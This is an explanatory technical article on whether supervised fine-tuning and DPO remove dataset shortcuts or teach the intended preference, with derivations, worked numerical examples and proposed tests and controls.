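# Do supervised fine-tuning and DPO remove dataset shortcuts or teach the intended preference?

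## What are dataset shortcuts, supervised fine-tuning and DPO?

A dataset shortcut is a feature of training examples that correlates with the right answer but does not make it right. Shortcuts matter for language models because developers teach a model how to respond largely by example. Two common methods for training a model further on examples are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO). SFT uses responses of the kind developers want and raises their probability. DPO uses pairs in which one response is better than the other and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. Either method can leave a model with the preference its developers intended, a habit that merely accompanied that preference in the data, or some of both.

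### A dataset with a shortcut in it

Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, deliberately built such a dataset. Each training item has a passage, a question to be answered from it, a correct answer and a wrong one. In the more contaminated version, 90% of the correct answers contain a date and none of the wrong answers do. One item asks when the motorcycle racer Marc Marquez made his world championship debut. The correct answer gives 13 April 2008, at the Portuguese Grand Prix, while the wrong answer says he was the youngest Spanish rider to take a pole position or a podium.

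The *intended preference* is the preference or value that a dataset is meant to teach, here for answers that are right according to the passage. A *core feature* is a property that makes a response better by that preference, so correctness is the core feature. The date is the *shortcut* because it correlates with the preferred response in training but does not make it better. Many papers call core features "causal features" and shortcuts "spurious features".

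Suppose the rules "prefer the correct answer" and "prefer the answer with a date" favor the same answer in nine pairs out of ten, and neither answer has a date in the remaining tenth. The date rule can only guess on those pairs, so it gets 95% of all pairs right, against 100% for the correctness rule. The data are therefore slight evidence against relying on dates alone, but not against a third rule, "prefer correct answers, and give a bonus for dates", which also gets every pair right. The data also don't show which rule the developers wanted, because an archive that wanted its answers to be correct and, wherever possible, dated could have assembled the same pairs.

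The problem is older than language-model training. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. A rule based on shape, location or the number of white pixels would classify every image correctly, both in that training set and in any test set drawn the same way. The network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when location no longer predicted the shape. Geirhos and colleagues write that which rule counts as the intended one is "clearly in the eye of the beholder".

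One way to separate spurious features from causal ones is to imagine editing them. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) assumes that changing a spurious feature while holding the causal features fixed does not change human preferences. For example, adding the year of a king's coronation to a correct account of why he abdicated should not change a careful judge's verdict. In the Marquez pair, however, the correct answer no longer answers the question if the date is removed. A feature can therefore be a shortcut across a dataset and still be the answer itself in particular items, so penalising dates everywhere would damage the answers to "when" questions.

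Whether a feature is a shortcut also depends on what the developers want. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, a report on a family of fully open models, intervened on length in their preference data so that one version would give concise responses. Brevity is part of the intended behaviour for that model, but length is a shortcut where annotators favour longer answers regardless of content. Moya and colleagues allow that spurious features may sway annotators. Such features are spurious because they should not govern the model's behaviour in use. Their editing test is therefore best read as a test against an idealised judge rather than the actual annotators.

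### Supervised fine-tuning

Write π(y | x) for the probability that a model gives to response y after prompt x. The SFT loss on one example is the negative log-probability of the example response:

L_SFT = −log π(y | x)

Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average of this loss. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 for a response to which the model assigns probability 1, 0.69 for probability 1/2, and 6.9 for probability 1/1000. A model writes a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so the loss is a sum over tokens, each predicted from the prompt and the tokens before it. In the Marquez example, SFT raises the probability of both the date and the unrequested phrase about his age that follows it.

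When the data pair a correct answer with a wrong one, SFT computes its loss only on the correct answer. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) points out that the SFT objective therefore doesn't stop the model from also raising the probability of bad responses that closely resemble the good ones.

### Direct Preference Optimisation

DPO's loss includes the wrong answer, as the rejected response in a preference pair. Each pair has a prompt x, a chosen response y_w and a rejected response y_l (w for "win", l for "lose"). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the method, starts from the Bradley-Terry model of choice. This model assumes that each response has a hidden score r, and that the probability of y_w beating y_l is σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability.

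The established way to use such data was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers first train a separate reward model to estimate r, then train the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of itself. That copy is the *reference model*, π_ref, and a setting called *beta* (β) fixes the size of the penalty. The second step has an exact solution on paper:

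π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for that prompt add up to one. Solving for the score gives r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so the awkward Z(x) term cancels. What remains is a quantity that developers can compute from the language model and its frozen copy, with no reward model and no reinforcement learning. This is the *margin*:

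margin = β × { log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] }

L_DPO = −log σ(margin)

The margin is β times the difference between how much training has changed the log-probability of the chosen response and how much it has changed that of the rejected one. The loss is small when training has made the chosen response much more likely relative to the rejected one. A made-up pair of responses, with β = 0.1, the value Shuieh and colleagues used, shows what the loss does and does not determine.

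| | Log-probability of chosen | Log-probability of rejected | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model, before training | −60 | −30 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Trained model, first case | −50 | −40 | 2 | 0.13 |
| Trained model, second case | −65 | −55 | 2 | 0.13 |

Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so the margin is zero whichever response the model already favors. In the first case, the chosen response becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable. In the second, both become less probable, the rejected one by more, and the loss is the same. *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) cites an empirical study in which DPO did lower the probability of the chosen responses. In both trained cases, the rejected response is still about 22,000 times more probable than the chosen one, because the reference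 model favored it so strongly. A low DPO loss means that the model has moved in the direction of the labels, but the model may still not write the chosen response.

β controls how far the model has to move from the reference model. A margin of 2 requires a relative shift of 20 in log-probability at β = 0.1, but only 4 at β = 0.5. The loss flattens once the margin is well above zero, so a large β lets the model fit the data while staying near the reference, and a small β lets it move further. The formula has no separate penalty for drift. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that the constraint is only implicit, through the reference model.

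Including both responses in the loss can make a large difference to how a model ranks them. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* compares SFT and DPO on the same 8-billion-parameter model, with the same data and training budget. It measures accuracy by how often the model gave the better response the higher log-probability. On a test set of 373 items, accuracy was 56.8% before training, 60.3% after SFT and 72.7% after DPO. On another set of 156 items, it was 56.4%, 58.3% and 91.7%, respectively. The paper attributes the gap to DPO training the same quantity that the test measures. That seems right, but it limits what the result can show here, since a model could rank good responses above bad ones either by learning what makes them good or by detecting an incidental feature that the bad ones share.

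The exact solution above assumes a model that can set the probability of each response independently, but a neural network cannot do this because the same parameters affect every response. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then settles on the closest set of scores that the network can express, weighted by how often each comparison occurs in the data. They construct a case with three responses whose true scores are 2, 3 and 1, and a model with a single parameter that can raise the first response's probability only by lowering the second's. If most of the comparisons are between the first and the third, DPO raises the probability of the first, lowers that of the second, which is the best of the three, and ends with a lower average score than the model had at the start. The mix of comparisons is enough to cause this drop in this model, even though the preferences come from the true scores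 and no shortcut is involved.

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu et al., 2024) introduced Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from individual responses labeled good or bad, so it doesn't need preference pairs. Like DPO, it uses the change in a response's log-probability from the reference model, but it compares that change with an estimate of how far the model has moved from the reference overall, rather than with the change for a rejected response.

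### Where the methods sit in training

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token across a very large body of text. SFT and DPO are part of post-training, which comes after. Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides post-training into three kinds of optimisation. SFT teaches the question-and-answer format and basic instruction-following. Preference fine-tuning, which includes DPO, trains the model on style and on preferences that are hard to write down. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then trains the model on problems, such as mathematics, whose answers a program can check.

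DPO usually follows SFT. Ettinger and colleagues trained their reasoning models with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning, and saw gains at each stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which adopted the Olmo 3 recipe without reinforcement learning, used 2.1 million examples for SFT but only 150,000 pairs for DPO. Rafailov and colleagues use the SFT model as the reference model when one exists. Otherwise, they create a reference model by training on the chosen responses alone. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that models trained with DPO but not SFT tended to ramble and invent whole conversations.

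The order of SFT and DPO also matters for shortcuts. If SFT has already taught a model to favour dates, the reference model favours them too. DPO measures every change from that reference model, so the margin starts at zero even though the model already has the shortcut.

### Removing a shortcut and instilling a preference

SFT or DPO can succeed on a dataset with a shortcut in two ways. *Removing the shortcut* means that the model relies on it less than it did before training. *Instilling the preference* means that the model responds more to the core features than it did before training. For the date dataset, we can test whether the shortcut was removed by comparing two equally correct answers, only one of which has a needless date. We can test whether the preference was instilled by comparing a correct answer with an incorrect one that uses dates in the same way.

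Training can remove a shortcut or teach the intended preference without doing the other. A model might stop favouring dated answers and be no better at telling a correct answer from a wrong one. In Moya and colleagues' analysis, adding pairs of equally good responses that differ in the shortcut weakens the model's reliance on it and leaves its learning of the causal features intact, which suggests that the two can change separately. The opposite outcome is just as possible, and training on the date dataset could easily produce it. A model that adopts the third rule, correctness plus a bonus for dates, has learned both the intended preference and the shortcut.

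Both definitions compare a model with itself before training. If the model did not favour dates then, training has no shortcut to remove and can at best avoid adding one. A model trained with DPO may favour dates less than one trained with SFT, yet more than it did before training. Accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset cannot show which of the two features the model has learned to use, because learning either one can raise it. Telling them apart requires test pairs in which the date does not coincide with the correct answer.

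## How can a removed shortcut be told from a learned preference?

Two models can do equally well on pairs that resemble the training data and still rely on different features. This is easiest to see in a *log-linear model*, a simplified model in which a response's log-probability is a weighted sum of its features, plus a constant for each prompt. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues show that the average margin in such a model is the sum of a core part and a shortcut part. Suppose correctness contributes 2.5 and the date 0.5 to one model's margin, while correctness contributes 1 and the date 2 to another's. Both models have a margin of 3 when the correct answer has the date. If the wrong answer has it instead, the first model's margin is 2, but the second's is −1, so the second model picks the wrong answer.

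### Three models that one test cannot tell apart

A hypothetical model picks the better response in 80% of the pairs where the shortcut points to it, but in only 40% of the pairs where the shortcut points to the worse response. Three different training runs turn this model into models X, Y and Z. The table shows percentages, except for the gap, which is in percentage points.

| | Shortcut points right | Shortcut points wrong | Test with shortcut right in 90% of pairs | Test with shortcut right in 10% of pairs | Shortcut gap | Balanced average |
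|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80 | 40 | 76.0 | 44.0 | 40 | 60 |
| X | 62 | 58 | 61.6 | 58.4 | 4 | 60 |
| Y | 95 | 55 | 91.0 | 59.0 | 40 | 75 |
| Z | 98 | 22 | 90.4 | 29.6 | 76 | 60 |

If the shortcut favors the better response in 90% of the training pairs, Y scores 91.0% and Z scores 90.4% on a test built the same way. Even a test with a couple of thousand pairs could easily miss that difference, although Y has become much better at telling good responses from bad ones and Z has mostly become more reliant on the shortcut. X has nearly lost the shortcut but scores worse than the model did before training, so a developer who chose models by this test would reject it.

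The *shortcut gap* is accuracy where the shortcut points to the right answer minus accuracy where it points to the wrong one. The *balanced average* is the mean of those two accuracies. In X, the gap falls from 40 points to 4 and the average stays at 60%, so training removed the shortcut without strengthening the preference. In Y, the average rises by 15 points and the gap doesn't change, while in Z only the gap grows.

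These two numbers summarize accuracies, which can't go below 0% or above 100%. If correctness contributes 5 to a model's margin and the date contributes 6, the model is right in every pair where the date points to the correct answer and wrong in every other pair. Its gap is 100 points and its average is 50%, the same average as a model with no preference for correct answers. If the two contributions are swapped, the model is right in every pair and its gap is zero, although the date still shifts the margin by 5. Researchers therefore also need tests that vary one feature at a time.

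### Suppressed and reversed tests

A *suppressed test* breaks the link between the shortcut and the right answer, while a *reversed test* pairs the shortcut with the wrong answer. The balanced average is the score on a suppressed test in which the shortcut points to the right answer half the time. A tester can also suppress a shortcut by leaving it out of every response, which measures how well the model does without the shortcut but not how badly the shortcut could mislead it.

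A reversed test exposes Z, whose accuracy drops to 29.6%, but does not separate X from Y, which score 58.4% and 59.0% for different reasons. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Selective Tie Learning* that a reversed test can also reward the wrong behavior. If training pushes a model to avoid the shortcut, that avoidance usually gives the right answer on a reversed test. A mirror image of Z, with 22% accuracy where the shortcut points to the right answer and 98% where it points to the wrong one, would score 90.4% there. It would score 60% on a suppressed test, no better than before training, so the two tests are best used together.

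The same paper has a good example of how to build these test sets. It took pairs from a safety dataset in which exactly one response was safe, and inserted different numbers of a blue diamond emoji into the two responses. In training, the safe response usually got more diamonds. In the reversed test it usually got fewer, and in the suppressed test a coin flip decided which response got more. Each pair had the same responses and the same two diamond counts in every test set, and only the assignment of the counts changed, so a drop in accuracy from one set to another can't come from harder questions.

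Both tests require knowing the shortcut in advance, and neither shows that the remaining accuracy comes from the intended preference. If correct answers in the date dataset also happened to copy more words from the passage, a model could rely on copying and do well on both tests.

### Pairs that differ only in the shortcut

A pair of equally correct answers tests for the shortcut directly if the only difference that matters is that one includes an unnecessary date.

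That proviso is hard to meet when a language model does the editing, because a rewrite tends to change tone and wording along with the target feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a double rewrite for each of five features (length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness). A language model first rewrote a response to have more of the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it. The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so both texts carried traces of rewriting.

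They also asked people to judge 100 pairs for each feature, with three judgements per pair. These judgements matter because a model should not always be indifferent to a feature. Although the models they tested favoured the version with a list in 89.5% of pairs, the reward models in the study disagreed with the human majority less on list structure than on any other feature, at about 15% of pairs. For vagueness and jargon, the disagreement was above 50%. A model should be indifferent to a needless date, which by stipulation adds nothing, but a list often does add something, so a tester has to compare the model's preference for lists with people's preference rather than with a 50% rate.

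*DynaCF* (2026) describes a related test for reward models. It neutralises surface properties of the chosen response, such as formatting or verbosity, and leaves the prompt and the rejected response unchanged. It then records how much the difference between the two scores changes and whether the ranking flips. A flip is more informative because it means the surface property decided the comparison. The method assigns a sensitivity of zero when it has no valid edit for a pair, so low sensitivity can also mean that nothing was tested.

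Without edits, the evidence is weaker. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that its reward model gives nearly the same average reward to chosen mathematical solutions of every length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length bins. This is encouraging, but long and short solutions may also differ in quality, so a penalty for length and a reward for thoroughness could cancel out and produce the same result.

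Even a perfect edit tests only whether the model relies on the shortcut. A model that is indifferent between all responses would pass every such test without having learned any preference.

### Counterfactual energy

Moya, Matlia and colleagues turn such pairs into a single number, which they call *counterfactual energy*. It is the mean squared margin on N pairs that differ only in the shortcut:

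E = (1/N) × Σ (margin on pair n)²

Margins of 2, −2, 1 and −1 on four pairs give an energy of (4 + 4 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5. Their plain average is zero, which would hide that the shortcut is moving the model's rankings in both directions. In a log-linear model with one shortcut feature, the margin on such a pair is β × w × d, where w is how much training changed the shortcut's weight and d is how much the two responses differ in the shortcut feature. The energy is then β² × w² × the mean of d², which is zero only if training left the weight unchanged.

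Energy therefore measures change from the reference model, which is not quite the same as reliance on the shortcut. Suppose the reference model already favours dated answers by 20 units of log-probability, and DPO with β = 0.1 removes that preference completely. The margin on each pair is −2 and the energy is 4. If training had left the preference alone, the energy would be 0. So energy is a good measure of whether training *added* a shortcut to a model that had none, but a misleading measure of whether training removed an existing one. To test removal, we need the sign of the margin and a measurement of the model's preference before training. A date also adds tokens, which lower the raw log-probability of any response, so a fair baseline would compare the added date with an irrelevant phrase of similar length.

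Energy also depends on the overall size of the margins. If further training doubles every margin, the energy quadruples but no ranking changes. Something like this may explain a result from the emoji task. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with DPO on the original pairs had 71.1% accuracy on the suppressed test and an energy of 20.7. The researchers then added 2,000 pairs, each containing the same safe response with and without its diamonds, labelled at random. Continuing to train the existing model on the enlarged dataset raised accuracy to 81.7%, but energy averaged 24.7. Restarting from the original model with the same data gave 84.0% accuracy and an energy of only 0.7. Over three seeds, the 95% interval for the continued model's energy is 20.5 to 28.8, so the increase is doubtful, but the interval does rule out a drop close to the one in the restarted models.

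The paper found the same disagreement between accuracy and energy in a task about choosing hotels, and concluded that higher accuracy does not by itself show that a model has stopped using the shortcut. That seems right, but a rise in energy also needs checking, because the shortcut could still have become less important relative to everything else. Reporting the energy alongside the mean squared margin on pairs that differ only in core features would help show whether it has.

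### Pairs that differ only in core features

The matching test of the preference compares a correct answer with an incorrect one, first when both have a date and then when neither does. The model with contributions of 5 and 6, which seemed to have no preference for correctness, would get all of these pairs right.

Changing only the core feature is often difficult. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) generates pairs of answers that differ mainly in one quality attribute, and warns that changing this attribute can also change correlated features. For example, adding a missing step to an explanation makes it longer. A tester can measure length and formatting after the edit and drop pairs that don't match on them, but this works only for features the tester thought to measure.

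Failure on these pairs is also ambiguous, because the model may not prefer correct answers or may be unable to tell which answer the passage supports. Asking it separately to identify the correct answer helps distinguish the two. If it can identify correct answers but doesn't favour them, the problem is its preferences, but if it can't identify them, it needs better reading comprehension first.

All of the tests so far require only four answers per question: correct with a date, correct without a date, incorrect with a date, and incorrect without a date. Two pairs of these answers differ only in correctness, and two differ only in whether they include a date. The remaining two pairs differ in both, with the date on the correct answer in one pair and on the incorrect answer in the other.

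### Transfer far from training, and looking inside

Edited pairs still resemble the training data in most respects. A model might favour correct answers to questions about a passage but show no such preference when it summarises a contract. Testing it in situations far from the training data shows how general the learned preference is, and may expose shortcuts that nobody listed. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) trains reward models on preferences with stated reasons. It makes a stronger claim for this method, calling accuracy on data unlike the training data "a reliable binary detector of causal disentanglement".

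This is too strong as a general rule, because good transfer counts against a shortcut only if the shortcut fails in the new setting. If the correct summaries of contracts also tend to contain more dates, a model that favours dates will transfer well. Poor transfer isn't decisive either, because the model may have the right preference but lack the knowledge to apply it to contracts.

Another approach is to *probe* the model, which means measuring what information its internal activations carry. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) show in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* that probes measure something different from behavioural tests. They pretrained small models on sequences from an artificial grammar and then used SFT on sequences that used only some of its rules. In the main example, which kept half of the rules, the models' use of the deleted rules soon fell from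 about half of the possible places to nearly none.

The researchers then replaced a retained rule in the models' inputs with a deleted rule that had the same meaning. The internal representations hardly changed, and the models could still use the deleted rule to predict what came next. This ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training steps. They saw a similar pattern in a model they pretrained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one.

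These results show that a feature can remain in a model's representations long after training has suppressed the related behaviour. None of them involved preference data or DPO, so they do not show how long a preference for dates would last. For the date dataset, a probe that detects dates is not evidence that the model favours them, because the model has to represent dates to answer "when" questions. To connect the representation with the preference, researchers would have to alter the representation and see whether the ranking of answers changes.

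### Controls

Researchers need several controls to attribute a difference in test results to SFT or DPO. Shuieh and colleagues' comparison of SFT, DPO and KTO, for example, lacks some of them.

The most basic control is the untuned model. Without its scores of 80% and 40%, X's 62% and 58% would look like the results of a weak model rather than one that has lost a shortcut. A study of removal therefore needs a score that also works before training, such as which of two length-matched responses has the higher log-probability, or how often the model writes a needless date. Moya, Matlia and colleagues count a pair as correct when the DPO margin favours the better response, which doesn't allow this comparison because the margin is always zero for the untuned model.

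Training a model on comparable data without the correlation shows how much the correlation itself contributes. If that model also had a shortcut gap of 40 points, the gap in Y would probably be left over from pretraining, and cleaning the dataset would not fix it.

It also helps to train a model on the shortcut alone, for example on pairs of equally correct answers in which the one with a date always wins. This shows how a model that relies only on the shortcut performs on each test. If that model is trained on passages and still does well on contracts, then success on contracts is not evidence of the intended preference.

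SFT and DPO should start from the same model and get equal amounts of training, but "equal" is hard to define because DPO processes two responses for every pair and SFT only one. The same number of steps can also have different effects at different learning rates. In Luo and colleagues' experiments with SFT, the time the model took to suppress a behaviour was inversely proportional to the learning rate, and the time it took to lose the representation was inversely proportional to the square of the rate. Halving the rate would therefore double the first time and quadruple the second. A reasonable remedy is to test both methods at several points in training and compare their shortcut gaps when their accuracy on ordinary pairs is the same. Otherwise, a method may seem to avoid the shortcut only because it has learned less overall.

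Finally, each condition needs several random seeds. In a one-seed run of the hotel task with a 4-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the reversed test was 55.7% with 300 added pairs, 46.0% with 400 and 62.6% with 500. Researchers who stopped at 400 could have concluded that adding more of these pairs lowers accuracy.

### When the features cannot be listed or separated

Most of these tests assume that someone can identify the shortcut and change it without changing what makes a response good. This is often false for real preference data. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues accept that causal and spurious factors are entangled in such data, so they ran their experiments on artificial tasks. There may also be no single correct list of features. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes how the features of interest depend on assumptions about the process that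 generated the data. For example, they may be the features that vary between paired observations or those that shift under an intervention.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, frame the difficulty as a problem of causal inference. They treat the prompt and the two responses as a treatment and the person's choice as its outcome. A causal question is then about what the person would have chosen had the responses been different, which the dataset never records. Observed choices can stand in for the missing ones under certain conditions, including that the people who judge one kind of response do not differ systematically from those who judge another, and that every combination of the relevant features has some chance of appearing. If two features always occur together, the data cannot separate their effects.

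The date dataset breaks the condition on combinations because it contains no wrong answer with a date. Ordinary data can break the condition on judges. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example, medical experts ask about niche topics, get answers full of jargon, and prefer such answers because of their profession. Jargon may then look like a sign of quality for all readers, although it is one only for experts. Whether jargon is a core feature or a shortcut therefore depends on who is asking, so neither label fits the whole dataset. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend collecting preferences on responses that researchers have deliberately altered, rather than relying on the comparisons users happen to produce.

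However, it is easier to find out what a trained model relies on than what its training data meant. Missing combinations limit what the data can teach, but a tester can still create them. For example, even if the training set had no wrong answers with dates, a tester can show the model thousands of them.

A language model can also propose the candidate shortcuts. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had one write surface patterns as small executable rules, and kept those that correlated with a label in two separate parts of the data. They then edited each pattern out of examples while preserving the meaning, and checked whether a trained classifier changed its predictions. On the same dataset of sentence pairs, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. On a sentiment task, the method found no pattern that the model exploited. A correlation in the data is therefore only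 a reason to run a test. The method is limited to patterns that a short rule can express, and on preference data they ran only the search for correlations, not the edits.

When the list of known shortcuts is incomplete, bad results are more informative than good ones. If changing only the date reverses a model's choice between two answers, the model relies on dates in that comparison, whatever else the list omits. A good result supports only the narrower claim that the model does not noticeably rely on dates of this kind in questions of this kind. Likewise, better performance on pairs matched for every known shortcut makes it more likely that the model has learned the intended preference, but does not rule out an unmatched shortcut.

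Features that nobody can separate are a smaller problem than they seem. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues point out that relying on a shortcut is harmless as long as it correlates with quality in use just as it did in training. If complete answers were always long, favouring length would do no harm. Harm arises when the shortcut no longer matches quality, as when a long answer leaves out the main point, and any such case can also serve as a test item.

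## What do supervised fine-tuning and DPO each do to a shortcut?

SFT moves a shortcut's frequency in the model's responses towards its frequency in the example responses. DPO raises the frequency above its level in the reference model if the shortcut is more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones, and lowers it if the shortcut is less common. The log-linear model makes both statements exact and shows why the two methods can produce very different shortcut frequencies from the same data.

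### The two gradients

Let φ(x, y) be the list of a response's features, for example a 1 if it has a date and a 0 if it doesn't, and let θ be the list of weights on those features. The log-linear model is then

log π(y | x) = θ · φ(x, y) − log Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities for a prompt add up to one. A higher weight on dates makes dated responses more probable relative to undated ones. The derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ is the response's own features minus the average features of everything the model might write for that prompt. The second term comes from Z(x). For a single training item, a step of gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to:

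SFT: φ(example) − average φ of the model's own responses

DPO: β × σ(−margin) × [φ(chosen) − φ(rejected)]

Averaged over a dataset, the SFT expression is zero once the model's responses show each feature as often as the examples do, so SFT settles there. In the DPO expression, the average over the model's own responses cancels because it is the same for the chosen and the rejected response. Moya and colleagues point out that DPO in this model is logistic regression on feature differences. The factor σ(−margin) is 1/2 at the start of training and shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin count for less.

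DPO does not push the model toward or away from a feature that is equally common in the chosen and rejected responses. Suppose 90% of the chosen responses and 90% of the rejected ones contain a numbered list, independently, while the model writes one 60% of the time. SFT on the chosen responses raises the model's rate to 90%, but DPO leaves it at 60%. SFT therefore teaches the model habits found throughout a dataset, such as the style of whichever model wrote the responses, and DPO does not. But neither objective has a term for whether a feature makes a response better, so DPO reinforces a date that appears more often in the chosen responses just as it reinforces correctness.

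### A shortcut in 90% of chosen responses

Suppose a date appears in 90% of chosen responses and, independently, in 60% of rejected ones, and the reference model includes a date 60% of the time. SFT on the chosen responses trains the model to include a date 90% of the time.

For DPO, only the pairs in which exactly one response has a date matter. The chosen response is the dated one in 0.9 × 0.4 = 36% of pairs, and the rejected response is the dated one in 0.1 × 0.6 = 6%. In the other 58%, both have a date or neither does. If m is the margin when only the chosen response has a date, the part of the average loss that depends on dates is

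−0.36 log σ(m) − 0.06 log σ(−m)

This is lowest when σ(m) = 0.36/0.42 = 6/7, so m = ln 6, or about 1.79. The dated response wins six out of seven informative pairs, and DPO's best margin is the log of those 6-to-1 odds.

The margin is β times the change in the weight on dates, so the weight has to change by (ln 6)/β. That multiplies the odds of a dated response by 6 to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1, the multiplier is 6¹⁰, or about 60 million. The reference odds were 60 to 40, or 1.5 to one, so the new odds are about 90 million to one. A model that fully minimised this loss would include a date almost every time, even though one in ten chosen responses has no date.

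More generally, for a single independent feature, the odds at the DPO optimum are

reference odds × (odds in chosen ÷ odds in rejected)^(1/β)

At β = 1, this gives odds of 1.5 × 6 = 9, or 90%, the same as SFT. DPO and SFT agree here because the rejected responses show dates exactly as often as the reference model does. At β = 0.5, the result is 98%, because a small β turns a moderate difference between chosen and rejected responses into near certainty. These calculations assume that the date is unrelated to the other features, because correlations change the optimum.

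### Training length and learning rate

Real training usually stops far short of that optimum. At the start, DPO's gradient on the date weight is β/2 times the difference between the two frequencies, or 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.015. SFT's gradient is the difference between how often the examples include a date and how often the model does, which is 0.3, or 20 times as large. The weight also has to move only a tenth as far to reach its optimum under SFT. The table below shows how often the model includes a date under plain gradient descent on the whole dataset, with a learning rate of 1 and β = 0.1.

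| Steps | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% |
| 10 | 85% | 64% |
| 100 | 90% | 86% |
| 1,000 | 90% | over 99.99% |

DPO adds less of the shortcut than supervised fine-tuning after 100 steps but more after 1,000, so the comparison depends on the number of steps. Changing the learning rate has much the same effect as changing the number of steps. These step counts do not carry over to language models, whose optimisers rescale the gradients, but the tendency to overshoot does not depend on the exact counts.

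Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, provide some evidence of where ordinary runs lie on this path. They added up the factor σ(−margin) for each of 1,000 pairs while training two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. After one epoch (a pass through the data), the tenth of the pairs with the largest totals held 11–12% of the sum, close to the 10% that equal weighting would give. After three epochs, they held 44% in one model and 52% in the other. DPO therefore weighted nearly all pairs equally during the first epoch. Under such weighting, the push on a shortcut depends mostly on how much more common it is in chosen responses than in rejected ones.

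With longer training, the pairs with the smallest margins increasingly determine the updates. In the date dataset of Shuieh and colleagues, 90% of correct answers and no wrong answers have a date. No pair penalises dates, so the optimal weight on them is infinite. Early on, this weight grows 90% as fast as the weight on correctness. But the undated pairs soon have the smallest margins, and they increase only the weight on correctness. Sasaki and Sato show that, when some set of weights ranks every pair correctly and training continues indefinitely, the direction of the total weight change approaches the one that maximises the smallest margin. In a log-linear model with just these two features, that direction is correctness alone. The weight on dates never falls, but it becomes small relative to the weight on correctness. A finite run may stop long before that happens.

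### Shortcuts the model already has

Suppose the model shows a shortcut in 80% of its responses before training. If developers try to fix this with balanced data, in which the shortcut appears in half of the chosen and half of the rejected responses, DPO leaves the rate at 80%. As many pairs favour the shortcut as oppose it, so the DPO loss is lowest when the model keeps the reference model's rate. SFT on the same chosen responses lowers the rate to 50%. The table shows the rate each method reaches on this dataset and three others.

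| Shortcut in chosen | Shortcut in rejected | SFT | DPO, β = 1 | DPO, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 50% | under 0.001% |
| 80% | 50% | 80% | 94% | over 99.99% |
| 90% | 95% | 90% | 65% | 0.2% |

In the last row, the shortcut rate starts at 80%. SFT raises it because the training examples contain the shortcut more often than the model's own responses do. DPO lowers it because the rejected responses contain the shortcut even more often than those examples. DPO lowers the rate only in datasets like the second and fourth, where the shortcut is more common in the rejected responses than in the chosen ones.

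DPO can then easily go too far. In the second row at β = 0.1, a model that nearly always used the shortcut ends up almost never using it, a new bias in the other direction. If the shortcut appears in 50% of the chosen responses, it would have to appear in 53.5% of the rejected ones for DPO to settle at 50% with that β. Nobody could set the frequencies in a real dataset that precisely, so in practice the result would depend on when training stops. SFT reaches 50% without this tuning, but 50% amounts to indifference only if responses with and without the shortcut would otherwise be equally probable. If good answers needed a date only a fifth of the time, a model that included one in half its answers would still overuse dates.

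The usual sequence of SFT followed by DPO can amplify the same shortcut twice. In the earlier example, SFT on the chosen responses raises the frequency of dates from 60% to 90%. If that model is then the reference for DPO on the same pairs, the optimum at β = 1 is 98%, compared with the 90% that either method would reach alone.

### From the log-linear model to a neural network

Parts of a language model work like a fixed list of features with one weight each, although the model as a whole does not. *MetaSteer* (2026) shows that the difference between the log-probabilities of two possible next tokens is a linear function of the model's final internal state, so the direct way to favour one token is to shift that state along a fixed direction. It then approximates DPO's effect near the starting point as such a shift. The approximation does not cover longer training, which can change the features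 themselves.

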